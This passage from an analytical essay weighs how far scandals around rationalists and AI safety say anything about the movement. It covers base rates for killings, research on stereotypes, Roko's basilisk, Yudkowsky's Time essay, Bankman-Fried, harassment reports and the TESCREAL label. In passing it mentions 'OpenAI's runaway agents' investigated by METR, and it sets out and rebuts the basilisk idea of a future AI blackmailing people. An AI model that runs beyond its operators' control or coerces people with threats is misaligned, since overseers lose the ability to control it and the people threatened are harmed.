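The Chinese robbers argument is strongest for enormous groups and common faults. Rationalists number in the thousands, and most groups of that size don't produce a splinter group that prosecutors link to several killings. Defenders who cite the argument therefore still have to calculate whether the size of the group explains the episode.

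### Killings in a community of 10,000

The US murder rate in 2025 was 4.1 per 100,000 people, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). That equals the lowest rate since the bureau began its estimates in 1936. The rate was higher for most of the community's history and reached 6.6 in 2020 and 2022. At a steady 5 per 100,000, the number of killings to expect from 10,000 average Americans over fifteen years is

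$$10{,}000 \times \frac{5}{100{,}000} \times 15 = 7.5$$

The FBI's actual rates for 2011 to 2025 add up to 7.9, although the bureau warns that its 2021 figure isn't comparable with the others.

Nobody has counted the rationalists, but there are estimates for effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within that movement, ran a survey in 2019 that 926 highly engaged people answered. It estimated what share of the community had taken part and scaled up. The forum discussion *What is the size of the EA community?* reports the resulting estimates of about 2,315 highly engaged effective altruists and 6,500 active ones (90% interval 4,700 to 10,000). For LessWrong, a user counted the member pages that Google had indexed and concluded in *Number of Members on LessWrong* that the forum probably had more than 9,000 members. Some of those accounts presumably belonged to people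 who had stopped reading it.

| Who counts as a member | Number of people | Expected killings, 2011–2025, at the national rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged effective altruists | 2,315 | 1.8 |
| Active effective altruists | 6,500 | 5.1 |
| Round figure for rationalists | 10,000 | 7.9 |

These figures are probably too high. The community was much smaller in 2011, and if it grew steadily from almost nothing to 10,000, its average size was 5,000 and the last figure falls to about 4. Its members also differ from average Americans. Many are young men, who murder more often than other people, but many are also well paid and highly educated, and such people murder far less often. Police don't record killers' incomes, so the size of the second correction is a guess. If youth and sex double the rate, and income and education divide it by ten, the expected number is a little under one.

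Crime figures from university campuses give a possible lower bound on the rate. Campus police forces covering more than 10 million students reported 11 murders in 2025, or about 0.11 per 100,000 students. At that rate, 10,000 people would commit fewer than 0.2 murders in fifteen years. This is surely too low for the rationalists, because students spend much of their time off campus, where other police forces record the crimes. A reasonable range for the community is therefore 0.2 to 8 murders, and the lower half seems more likely.

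A single murder by a rationalist would thus be unsurprising, and a critic could learn little from it. Several killings look like more than the community's share, but that comparison treats killings as independent events. This is roughly right for ordinary murders. The FBI's 2025 figures show 15,522 victims in 14,365 homicide incidents, so most incidents had one victim. It is wrong for several deaths linked to one small group, whose members knew and may have influenced each other.

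Suppose a community of about 10,000 people should expect one killing in fifteen years. If killings were independent, five or more would happen by chance in only about one such community in 270, so five would be reasonable grounds to suspect that its members were unusually violent. But if one household committed all five, the other 9,990 or so members have done nothing that needs explaining, and the questions are how that household became so dangerous and whether the community contributed.

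Counting the deaths as one event doesn't settle the matter in the community's favour. Most murders come out of quarrels, robberies and failed relationships, so the national rate doesn't show how often a community of educated people produces a violent splinter group. That probably happens much less often than one murder per 10,000 people in fifteen years. But one event is very weak evidence about a rate, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

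Critics should also count the killings and the population from the same group. If they include violence by anyone who has read that AI may kill everybody, they have to include all those readers in the population. Coxon's thread alone had 173 million views by late September, according to Johnston. One person can account for many views. If the views came from, say, 50 million people, that audience would commit about 2,000 murders a year at the American rate, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

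### What the extremes reveal about the average

Even a community that really does have more extreme members than others need not have strange members on average. Suppose that people vary along some trait, such as willingness to act on an unusual belief, and that the trait follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average. In an ordinary population, about 68% of people are within one standard deviation of it, and only about 1 in 740 is more than three above it. If a group has $N$ members, an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected number beyond a threshold $t$ is

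$$N \times \left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With 10,000 members and a threshold of 3, the results are:

| Group average | Spread | Members beyond the threshold | Members above the ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 26 | 58% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 62 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62 | 69% |

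Raising the average by a fifth of a standard deviation nearly doubles the number of extreme members, while widening the spread by a fifth more than quadruples it and leaves the typical member ordinary. The wider group also has about 62 members at the opposite extreme, who are exceptionally unwilling to act on unusual beliefs, but newspapers don't write about them.

The last two groups in the table have the same number of extreme members for different reasons, so a critic who counts only those members can't tell whether a community is strange or just varied. A survey of a few hundred ordinary members could distinguish the two, because half of the varied group would be above the national average, compared with more than two thirds of the strange group. Even the ordinary group has about 14 extreme members, so finding one is almost no evidence that a community is unusual.

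Rationalists are plausibly an unusually varied group. A forum that welcomes people with odd ideas and rarely turns them away will probably attract some very sensible people and some very unstable ones. But nobody has measured this, and real traits may not follow a bell curve closely, especially at the extremes. The possibility is also only partly comforting for the community's institutions, because an organisation that knows it attracts more extreme people than most has more reason to be careful about whom it admits, houses and funds.

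### How people generalise from extreme members

People don't usually calculate proportions when they hear about a group. In 1978 the psychologist Myron Rothbart and his colleagues had students read about fifty members of a group, ten of whom had committed crimes. Some students read about minor crimes and others about serious ones, such as murder. Those who read about serious crimes later remembered a larger share of the group as criminals, though it was 20% in both cases. The researchers found the same effect with men's heights: when the men over six feet were extremely tall, people remembered there being more of them. A guide to a psychology textbook from the publisher Zanichelli (2016) concludes more broadly that distinctive members disproportionately affect stereotypes, and that meeting ordinary members does little to correct the impression.

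The subjects in these experiments were students, and the groups were invented. But if the effect holds outside the laboratory, one murder will make people remember a community as having more wrongdoers than they heard about.

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2015) offer an explanation in *Stereotypes*. In their model, people thinking about a group recall the types of person that most distinguish it from other groups, even if those types are rare. In the table above, people beyond the threshold are 4.6 times as common in the more varied group as in the ordinary one, and no milder trait distinguishes the two groups so sharply. Someone who thinks this way would picture the whole community as resembling 0.6% of its members. The model predicts the worst errors when two groups are nearly alike, because then only the extremes distinguish them.

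Social media makes extreme members even easier to notice. Pew Research Center (2019) studied a year of public tweets by American adults and found that the median user never tweeted about national politics. According to Courthouse News, 6% of users wrote 73% of the tweets on the subject. In a 2024 review of this kind of research, Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel compared social media to a funhouse mirror. They reported that 10% of users produce about 97% of political tweets, according to TechSpot. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* notes that the most active users also tend to hold more extreme opinions than the public.

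*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three surveys of 1,090 Americans. On average, participants thought that about 41% of active accounts on Reddit, a discussion site, had posted a severely toxic comment in an eighteen-month period. The true figure was 3.1%. Those accounts produced about a third of all content on the site, toxic or not, and participants estimated that share almost correctly.

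Participants also recognised toxic comments when they saw them, so they had not misunderstood the definition. But the size of their error depends on that definition. The researchers counted a comment as severely toxic if their software predicted that nine in ten people would find it so. When they lowered the threshold to five in ten, the share of accounts rose from 3.1% to 33.1%, much closer to the guess of 41%. The same can happen in an argument about rationalists. If a critic counts members as extreme for saying something callous about the future of humanity, and a defender counts only those who have hurt somebody, they will give very different figures for how many members are extreme, and they may both be right.

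The best evidence about real movements comes from research on political parties. For *The Perception Gap*, Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) surveyed 2,100 American adults in the week after the 2018 elections. Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with seven statements, then guessed how many people in the other party did. On average, people thought 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when only about 30% did. Republicans guessed that about half of Democrats considered most police officers bad people, but only 15% did. Democrats guessed that 51% of Republicans accepted that racism still exists in America, but 79% did.

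The people who followed the news most closely were almost three times as inaccurate about the other party's views as those who followed it only now and then. This is a correlation, and strongly partisan people may read more news. The results also depend on which statements the survey used. For example, Democrats guessed almost exactly how many Republicans thought Donald Trump was a flawed person. More in Common, the organisation behind the survey, explains that "extreme" means what the other party considers extreme.

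Later surveys found similar gaps with different questions. Deseret News (2024) describes a survey of 5,005 people that More in Common ran after the 2024 election. Republicans again greatly underestimated how proud Democrats were to be American. Two smaller studies asked about support for political violence. In *Democrats overestimate Republicans’ support for political violence more than vice versa*, Democrats guessed that 29.6% of Republicans supported it, but only 1.83% of Republicans said they did. Some supporters of violence would no doubt lie to a pollster, but probably too few to close that gap.

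*American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes* (Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, 2024), a larger set of studies with 9,405 participants in all, found a different kind of mistake. Participants placed twenty tokens on an eleven-point scale to show where twenty Democrats or Republicans stood on abortion, guns or the border, rather than giving a single number. In the nationally representative sample, people were about as likely to make a party's average member too moderate as too extreme. But they underestimated how much members differ from each other by more than a factor of two, even in their own party. They also tended to place the most extreme tokens first, which suggests that extreme people came to mind first. Asking for a single quick answer may therefore produce a stereotype that people would correct if they thought for longer.

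The token method reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it. In an experiment that compared the two methods, the true distance between the parties was 3.0 to 3.7 points. People who gave a single number estimated it at 5.7 to 6.4, and people who placed tokens estimated it at 4.8 to 5.2.

Hearing about one extreme rationalist could badly mislead someone who underestimates how varied the community is. If they think it is half as varied as it really is, a member three standard deviations from the average will seem to be six away, which in a bell curve happens about once in a billion people. They will reasonably conclude that the average member must be much stranger than they had thought, although an ordinary group of 10,000 has about 14 people this extreme. Nobody seems to have asked the public how many AI safety researchers hold extreme views, so we don't know how much this mistake affects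 the present dispute.

### Who chooses the episodes about AI

Reporters would have covered the Zizian killings whatever anyone thought of AI. But the backlash after Coxon's resignation brought many older stories back into circulation, and Johnston tried to find out who was spreading them. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another linked AI safety to the "woke left", and a third criticised METR, the organisation that had investigated OpenAI's runaway agents. All nine predated the resignation and rose sharply just after it.

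Johnston attributes much of this activity to a network of accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House. He names the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps pay for such advocacy. The White House retweeted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who see fears about AI as corporate hype.

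This is decent evidence that people with a financial or political interest helped to spread the attacks. It is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign, because people who already disliked AI safety would have reacted to the same news at the same time anyway. Johnston searched for accounts that made these attacks, so his data can't show how large the backlash was compared with the support for Coxon. He is not neutral either, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. He concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Parker Thayer made much the same charge against the other side when he complained that connected "doomer" accounts had spread Coxon's thread.

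A motive for spreading a story doesn't make the story false. But a search for damaging stories does reduce what each one can show. Suppose that a well-run community of a certain size produces three embarrassing episodes in fifteen years on average, and a badly run one produces six. If episodes are independent, the chance that a community with an expected number $\lambda$ has at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

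The chance of finding at least one episode is 95% for the well-run community and 99.8% for the badly run one. A determined critic will therefore find an episode in almost any community of either kind, and the likelihood ratio of finding one is only 1.05. Counting every episode and finding six would give a ratio of about 3.2. A careful total can be fairly good evidence of bad management even when a single story from the same list is almost worthless.

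An episode counts once, however often people mention it. A reader who sees Roko's basilisk in forty posts has learned about one episode from 2010, and perhaps something about the people who keep posting it.

### Episodes that stay hidden

All of this assumes that the known episodes are the only ones. Groups have good reasons to hide embarrassing behaviour, and victims often have reasons to stay silent, so the true number may be much higher. Alexander allowed for this in his Slate Star Codex post when he estimated how common police brutality was, assuming that fifty cases went unreported in the news for every one he heard about. Fifty was a guess, but multiplying the known cases by a number near that could make a reassuring rate alarming.

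How many cases the count misses depends on the offence. People can rarely conceal a killing for long, so the homicide total should be fairly reliable, although it might miss an ordinary murder by someone who happened to read LessWrong. Harassment, coercion and the misuse of money can stay hidden for years. To address this problem in official crime statistics, the US Justice Department runs a separate survey, described by the FBI, that asks households about both reported and unreported crimes.

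Concealment can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public knows of 10 cases of harassment among 10,000 rationalists and 20 among 10,000 people in a similar profession. If the rationalists hide nine cases in ten and the profession hides half, the true numbers are 100 and 40, so the rationalists have two and a half times as many cases rather than half as many. If both groups hide the same share, the ratio between the known cases is correct.

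It is unclear whether rationalists hide more than other people. In the close social scene that Duncan describes, people have a strong reason to keep quiet, because complaining could lose them both their job and their social life. Viliam, a committed LessWrong user, learned only years later that Anna Salamon had tried to keep the Zizians' alleged leader out of a fellowship. But rationalists also discuss their own failures in public at great length, and journalists and political opponents have been searching their history for some time, so they get much more scrutiny than a typical accounting firm.

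A confidential survey of current and former members would help, particularly if an outside organisation ran it and used the same questions that researchers have put to other professions. People who left unhappy are the most likely to know of hidden cases, so the survey would have to reach them, even though they are the least likely to answer an invitation from the community. Evidence that an organisation had known about abuse and suppressed the complaints would be a stronger reason not to let it shape policy than the abuse alone, because a regulator has to rely on such organisations to report their own mistakes.

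## Whether the episodes are fringe or central

Counting a movement's episodes means deciding which ones belong to it. Defenders of AI safety tend to call the embarrassing episodes fringe, while some critics think the strangest people matter most.

Four questions help decide how central an episode is. Did the movement's leaders endorse it? Did the people involved hold office in the movement's institutions or fund it? How did other members react at the time? Does the act or belief follow from premises that most members share?

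Members' reactions are most informative before outsiders take an interest, because condemning an episode is easy once newspapers have reported it. The question about premises is the easiest to abuse. Someone who believes that smoking kills can conclude that people should burn down cigarette factories only by also believing that arson is acceptable when it saves lives. Most doctors accept the premise about smoking but reject the one about arson. A critic who says that an act follows from a movement's beliefs should therefore list the extra premises needed to justify the act and ask how many members hold them.

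| Episode | Did leaders endorse it? | Office or money? | Members' reaction | Does it follow from shared premises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's basilisk | No | No | Mostly rejected it | Only with several more |
| The ban on discussing it | Yes, Yudkowsky imposed it | Yes | Some complained | Partly |
| Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in Time | Yes, he wrote it | Yes | Many agreed, some objected | Yes, if the danger is great enough |
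| Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud | No | Yes, a major funder | Condemned it once it was public | Disputed |
| The Secular Solstice | Yes | Yes | Hundreds attend | Partly |
| Reported sexual harassment | No | In some reported cases | Complaints, some reportedly mishandled | No |

A central episode can still be harmless, and a fringe one can be terrible.

### Roko's basilisk and the ban

A LessWrong user called Roko posted his argument in July 2010. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if neither does, each gets $1. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $15. Refusing pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get $1 each. But a player who faces an exact copy of herself knows they will both make the same choice, so she will get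 either $10 or $1. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory of decision-making that recommends cooperating in such cases.

Roko applied this reasoning to players who live at different times:

1. Someone who can predict exactly how a future AI will behave is in a similar position to the player facing her copy, because her prediction and the AI's choice will match.
2. The AI could therefore threaten her before it exists. If it is going to punish people who did not help, she will foresee this and help.
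3. A benevolent AI would want people to have worked harder at preventing catastrophes. It would therefore have a reason to threaten anyone who knew about the danger but did not give all their spare income to reducing it.
4. The threat works only on people who have thought of it, so they are the ones the AI would punish, and reading the argument puts the reader at risk.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with goals of this kind. Many retellings reverse this and have him urging people to help build the machine.

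Other users rejected the argument at once. By the time the AI exists, it can't change what people did earlier, so punishing them would only waste resources. The threat also requires the victim to know the AI's reasoning in far more detail than anyone does. And people can defeat it by refusing all blackmail. Suppose the AI gains $b$ from each person who gives in and spends $c$ on punishing each person who doesn't. If a share $p$ of people give in, a policy of punishment pays only if

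$$p\,b > (1 - p)\,c$$

If nobody gives in, $p$ is zero and the AI can only lose.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject. The ban lasted five years, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*. He later called his outburst foolish and said he had never believed Roko's version, but had feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit in spreading it. In a 2010 comment, he said he was banning the subject partly because the post might give people nightmares, which is an ordinary reason for a moderator to remove something. He also said that thinking about such blackmail in enough detail might give a future machine a motive to carry it out, although he doubted that anyone knew enough for this to happen.

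Anyone with a few points on LessWrong could post there, so the post shows what one user thought. The ban is better evidence about the movement, because Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, imposed it. He took an abstract danger seriously enough to suppress discussion of it, and he misjudged the effect, since the ban made the argument famous. The ban also prevented LessWrong users from explaining that they disagreed. For years the main account of the episode was on RationalWiki, a site hostile to the forum. A 2021 copy of its article *Roko's basilisk* says that some LessWrong users took the argument "quite seriously", but that neither the forum nor Yudkowsky advocated it. In July 2026, West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* still quoted a critic who called the basilisk an unhinged belief.

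In a 2016 community survey of readers of LessWrong and related blogs, 75 of the 1,469 people who answered a question about Roko's argument (5%) said it was correct. Another 23% said it was correct but its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 72% said it was wrong. About 6% had at some point worried about it for a day or longer. Some of the 75 were probably joking or confused, since eight of them also said they did not know what the argument was. The survey came six years after the post and reached only people who chose to take part, but it is better evidence of what readers believed than the ban is.

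### The Time essay

In March 2023, Yudkowsky argued in Time that a proposed six-month pause in AI development was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on training large new AI systems, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his plan, states would shut down the largest clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over time.

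*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a LessWrong post that shares the essay's title, quotes its most disputed passages. According to the essay, if a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Diplomats should also make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

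Critics often shortened Yudkowsky's proposal. The summary in Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* describes him as calling for airstrikes on "any country" that tries to build new clusters, although his proposed target was a data centre that broke an international ban. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is closer to what he wrote. He ranked extinction as worse than nuclear war, but he asked governments to accept a risk of war, not to start one.

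Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, objecting that he never wrote of "bombing datacenters" and that people who accuse him of wanting to use nuclear weapons on them have invented a quotation. He distinguishes a law, which people can predict and obey, from violence by individuals, which he says could not stop AI because other companies would carry on. If North Korea built an illegal data centre, he would have other countries warn it and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the building with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would answer with nuclear weapons, but he would have the data centre destroyed despite that possibility. The misquotations exaggerate his position, but he still accepts some risk of nuclear retaliation.

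Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier reply on Twitter that "politics rests on force" and that writers should admit it. A LessWrong comment beginning *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces the reply. The blogger Ozy Brennan defends him on different grounds, arguing in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other goals since 1945, for example when NATO countries decided to help Ukraine.

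Whether the proposal is reasonable depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airstrike on a data centre has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people. The strike would then cause an expected 100 million deaths. If the data centre would otherwise have a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people, leaving it alone would cause an expected four billion deaths. If that chance were 1%, leaving it alone would cause an expected 80 million deaths, and the strike would be the worse choice. This assumes that a strike would end the danger, which it might not if the country could rebuild somewhere safer. One LessWrong commenter, who put the risk at about 1%, wrote that Yudkowsky's proposals were "deranged" at that level but that everyone would support them at 50%.

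The essay is therefore central to the rationalist movement, though effective altruists and other AI safety researchers don't have to accept it. But a critic who cites it as proof of bad judgement is mostly restating a disagreement about how likely extinction is. Legislators who take Yudkowsky's advice should still know how much risk he is asking them to accept.

### Bankman-Fried's money

Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. His charitable fund had paid for AI safety research and other longtermist projects. Effective altruists accepted his money and held him up as an example of how to do good by getting rich, so they can't reasonably call him fringe.

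Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud itself and that every large movement includes people who do evil things. Critics reply that the fraudster may have been applying the movement's own reasoning. Effective altruists often compare actions by their expected benefit. Someone who did this with no aversion to risk would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling his fortune and a 49% chance of losing everything, because on average it would leave him 2% richer. After ten such bets, his fortune would be about 22% larger on average, but he would have only a 0.12% chance of having any money left.

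That reasoning could explain recklessness, but it explains stealing from customers only if people also believe that a good cause justifies theft. Brennan points out that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, has consistently advised people against taking harmful jobs. But Brennan also grants that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some conclusions of moral philosophy, and that the danger comes from this. A movement that encourages people to follow arguments further than usual needs firmer rules against lying and stealing than other movements do.

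Large investment firms trusted Bankman-Fried too, so his fraud is not strong evidence that effective altruists are especially gullible. How the movement's institutions dealt with a donor many of them depended on is more relevant. If their leaders had good reason to distrust him before FTX collapsed and took his money anyway, that would count against their fitness to shape policy, even if they sincerely condemned him later.

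### A ceremony in Berkeley

In December 2025, nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley concert hall for the Secular Solstice, an annual rationalist ceremony. According to Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of Duncan's essay, a live band and a choir of 28 performed. Songs and speeches moved from humanity's distant past to its uncertain future while the organisers put out the lights one by one. Many attendees worked for organisations that build AI or try to restrain it.

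The Solstice ceremony is central to the rationalist community by most of the four tests, but it is harder to say what the ceremony is evidence of. The abstract of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a paper on thought experiments about superintelligence, calls expectations of such a machine an example of "implicit religion", and the Solstice seems to fit that description better than the basilisk does. But people also held candlelit vigils out of fear of nuclear war, and nuclear weapons were real. People who believe they face a terrible danger will probably find some way to mourn and encourage one another, whether or not they are right.

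The ceremony might also strengthen the friendships that make the belief hard to give up, but churches and political parties have the same effect on their members, so a critic would have to show that the effect is unusually strong here. Who attends matters more than the ritual. Huxiu's summary of Duncan's essay puts the AI companies' evaluators and the people they evaluate in one core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, which would be just as worrying without the ceremony.

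### Gyges and the smokescreen

The writer SE Gyges rejects the idea that such people are on the fringe. In an October 2026 essay, Gyges alleges that the intellectual centre of AI safety is a "sex cult" around Yudkowsky and that everyone else in the field is "in effect, a smokescreen" for it.

The case for Yudkowsky's influence is strong. According to Gyges, Yudkowsky introduced Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who helped fund their company, DeepMind. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is AI with general human-level abilities) and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Elon Musk attended an AI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and an effective altruism conference in California that August. Musk co-founded OpenAI that December. Gyges also quotes a pseudonymous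 senior OpenAI employee who mocks Yudkowsky's circle but calls him one of the most powerful philosophers of the century.

Gyges had published a first version in September as a thread, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult* (2026). The thread adds that Yudkowsky's institute popularised the phrase "AI alignment", and that in 2013 the institute's blog described Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as a member of the effective altruism community. Gyges thinks nearly all arguments about AI safety are still about Yudkowsky's extinction scenario.

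This evidence should stop defenders from treating Yudkowsky as a marginal eccentric, but it shows influence rather than control. A person who controls an organisation can make it do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Yudkowsky wants the leading companies to stop, yet they have built ever more powerful systems, which would be very surprising if he controlled them. Altman's tribute credits him with speeding up the technology he wants to halt. Yudkowsky himself writes that if Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him.

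His influence on legislators may be growing. He says he told supporters of a proposed ban on new American data centres that a superintelligence in another country would be just as deadly, and that they later added limits on exporting GPUs. He thinks it plausible that his words had some effect. Senator Bernie Sanders also met him in March 2026. But a legislator can reject an adviser's advice. Funders often have more direct power, because an organisation that loses its main grant may have to close. A critic worried about control should therefore examine who has the power to dismiss people or withdraw funding.

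The word "smokescreen" also makes the theory hard to test. Gyges observes that people who hold Yudkowsky's ideas often deny it, for instance by calling themselves "rationalist adjacent". That may be true, but a researcher who had nothing to do with him would deny it too. If she would deny it whether or not she held his ideas, her denial is not evidence either way. Her publications, her funding and the date when she first worried about AI would be better evidence.

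Many people outside Berkeley were concerned about AI years ago. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, 69% of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Even for people who got the idea from Yudkowsky, the concern is their own if they examined the idea and accepted it.

### Private lives and reported abuse

Gyges's accusation also depends on combining two largely unrelated kinds of conduct. Some people in the Bay Area's AI world have several partners or attend sex parties, and others report that colleagues harassed or assaulted them. Consensual sex between adults is not evidence about their judgement of AI, but abuse harms people and may show how institutions treat complaints.

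In November 2026 the Washington Free Beacon combined the two. In *'Horrifying': Meet the Anthropic Researcher Behind Silicon Valley's 'Consensual Non-Consent' Orgies*, Sibarium (2026) reported on parties where guests consent in advance to rough treatment and can end it with a safe word. He also reported that the parties had led to allegations of sexual assault and that some women felt pressured to attend.

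Two days later Elizabeth Nolan Brown criticised this coverage in Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026). She thinks the practices are fairly standard among people who enjoy such things, and notes that San Francisco has attracted sexual experimenters since the Beat writers. She mainly objects to the suggestion that the parties hold back women's careers. She says the article she criticises has no hint of evidence that anyone at the AI companies pressed female employees to attend, and she thinks it mentions workplace pressure to make gossip look like news.

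Brown is right that a claim about pressure at work needs evidence from work. Evidence that a manager invited subordinates, or that women who declined lost opportunities, would change the case. But showing that a practice is ordinary doesn't rebut an allegation of assault, because assault is by definition something the person did not agree to. Investigators have to examine each allegation separately.

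Other reports are about harassment within the movement. In February 2023, *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023) described seven women connected to effective altruism who said they had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault in the community. In October 2026, three women who work in AI safety and related effective altruist organisations began to collect further accounts in confidential calls. *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026) says they had already heard many first-hand reports of missing or ineffective complaints procedures, dismissive employers and mishandled cases, including Lorenz's own. The three women want large funders such as Coefficient Giving to require minimum standards from the organisations they support.

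These accounts don't give a rate of harassment to compare with other professions, but they could show how particular organisations handled complaints. Harassment becomes part of a movement's mainstream if institutions tolerate it, even if no leader endorses it. If Lorenz and her colleagues document that one organisation ignored serious complaints, that would count heavily against giving it a role in policy, but much less against a research group in another city with a proper complaints procedure.

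Private relationships matter in a similar way when one partner has professional power over the other. Two researchers who are dating need not tell the public, but a grant-maker who is dating an applicant should tell her employer and leave the decision to someone else, whether the relationship is monogamous or polyamorous.

### Drawing the boundary

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru draw the widest boundary in this dispute. They coined the label TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology. Extropians and cosmists want humanity to settle space and to create or become new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. The other three outlooks are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Brennan, Torres presents all seven as a single dangerous ideology, a secular religion that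 promises a heaven built by technology. Torres asks what its followers would refuse to do to reach that heaven.

Brennan finds the label useful for showing outsiders which assumptions people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that halting it would kill people. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future and that intelligent life descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice that both believe in elections.

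But Brennan denies that people who share these assumptions share an ideology. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres's case also depends heavily on thought experiments, such as whether it is better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that academic philosophy is full of repugnant examples, and that Torres has found little evidence that anyone has acted on the ones Torres cites.

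A wide label also makes scandals easier to find. If each of seven groups has a 20% chance of producing a serious scandal in some period, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.8^7 \approx 79\%$$

A critic who uses the label can then attribute the scandal to all seven groups. This is especially misleading when the groups disagree about the policy in question, as Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's do.

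Defenders can make the opposite mistake by drawing the boundary too narrowly. This is the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, meets one who does, and replies that he is no true Scotsman. An effective altruist who says that Bankman-Fried never really belonged to the movement commits this fallacy, unless she was already saying so while he was giving money away. Critics make the reverse mistake when they call a researcher a rationalist because she worries about AI, and treat her denial as proof. A simple remedy is to check how both sides described the person before the scandal.

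A related charge is the motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the critic has gone. Defenders could accuse Gyges of this if, when challenged on the claim that AI safety is mostly a sex cult, Gyges defended only the claim that Yudkowsky has been influential. Critics could say the same of anyone who predicts near-certain extinction but, when questioned, defends only the claim that AI carries serious risks.

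The motte-and-bailey charge is often mistaken, because the bold claim may belong to someone else. *Mottes, Baileys, Strawmen, and Cherry Groves* (2021), a blog post about a dispute over critical race theory, asks how often one person's bailey is another's straw man. The blogger had denied that most scholars in the field held an extreme view, and an opponent accused him of retreating. He answered that most of them had never held it, and that a few foolish quotations from a large field do not make a view representative. If Yudkowsky demands a worldwide ban and a researcher at another institute wants only better testing, they disagree with each other, and neither has retreated. A critic can check this by asking each of them which claim they are prepared to defend.

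Both sides should also draw the movement's boundary the same way for people who help their case and people who hurt it. A defender who counts Geoffrey Hinton as part of a broad movement of people worried about AI can't switch to a narrow definition to exclude Bankman-Fried, who funded that movement. A critic who blames everyone worried about AI for Bankman-Fried has to include Hinton too, which makes it much harder to describe the whole group as a cult in Berkeley.

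## Whether shared ideas contributed to the violence

A movement can contribute to violence that all its leaders reject. The violence might follow directly from its ideas, or the ideas might only make violence easier to justify for someone who adds a few beliefs of their own. Its social life might attract vulnerable people and isolate them from everyone else, almost regardless of what its members believe. The movement might also have contributed nothing, because any group of thousands can include a few people who become violent for unrelated reasons.

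| Relation between the movement and the act | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Its ideas recommend the act | Leading writers endorse such acts, and the members who follow them most closely approve |
| Its ideas make the act easier to justify | The attacker argued for violence from these ideas beforehand, adding premises that most members reject |
| Its social life attracts or isolates vulnerable people | The attacker was in trouble on arrival or lost outside friends afterwards, and other groups in the movement with different ideas also went wrong |
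| Coincidence | An ordinary motive explains the act, and members are no more violent than similar people elsewhere |

More than one of these can be true of the same case. When ideas are the suspected cause, it matters a great deal when the person first expressed them, because an argument they published years before an attack may have led to it, while one they first gave to a judge may be an excuse.

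### The Zizians

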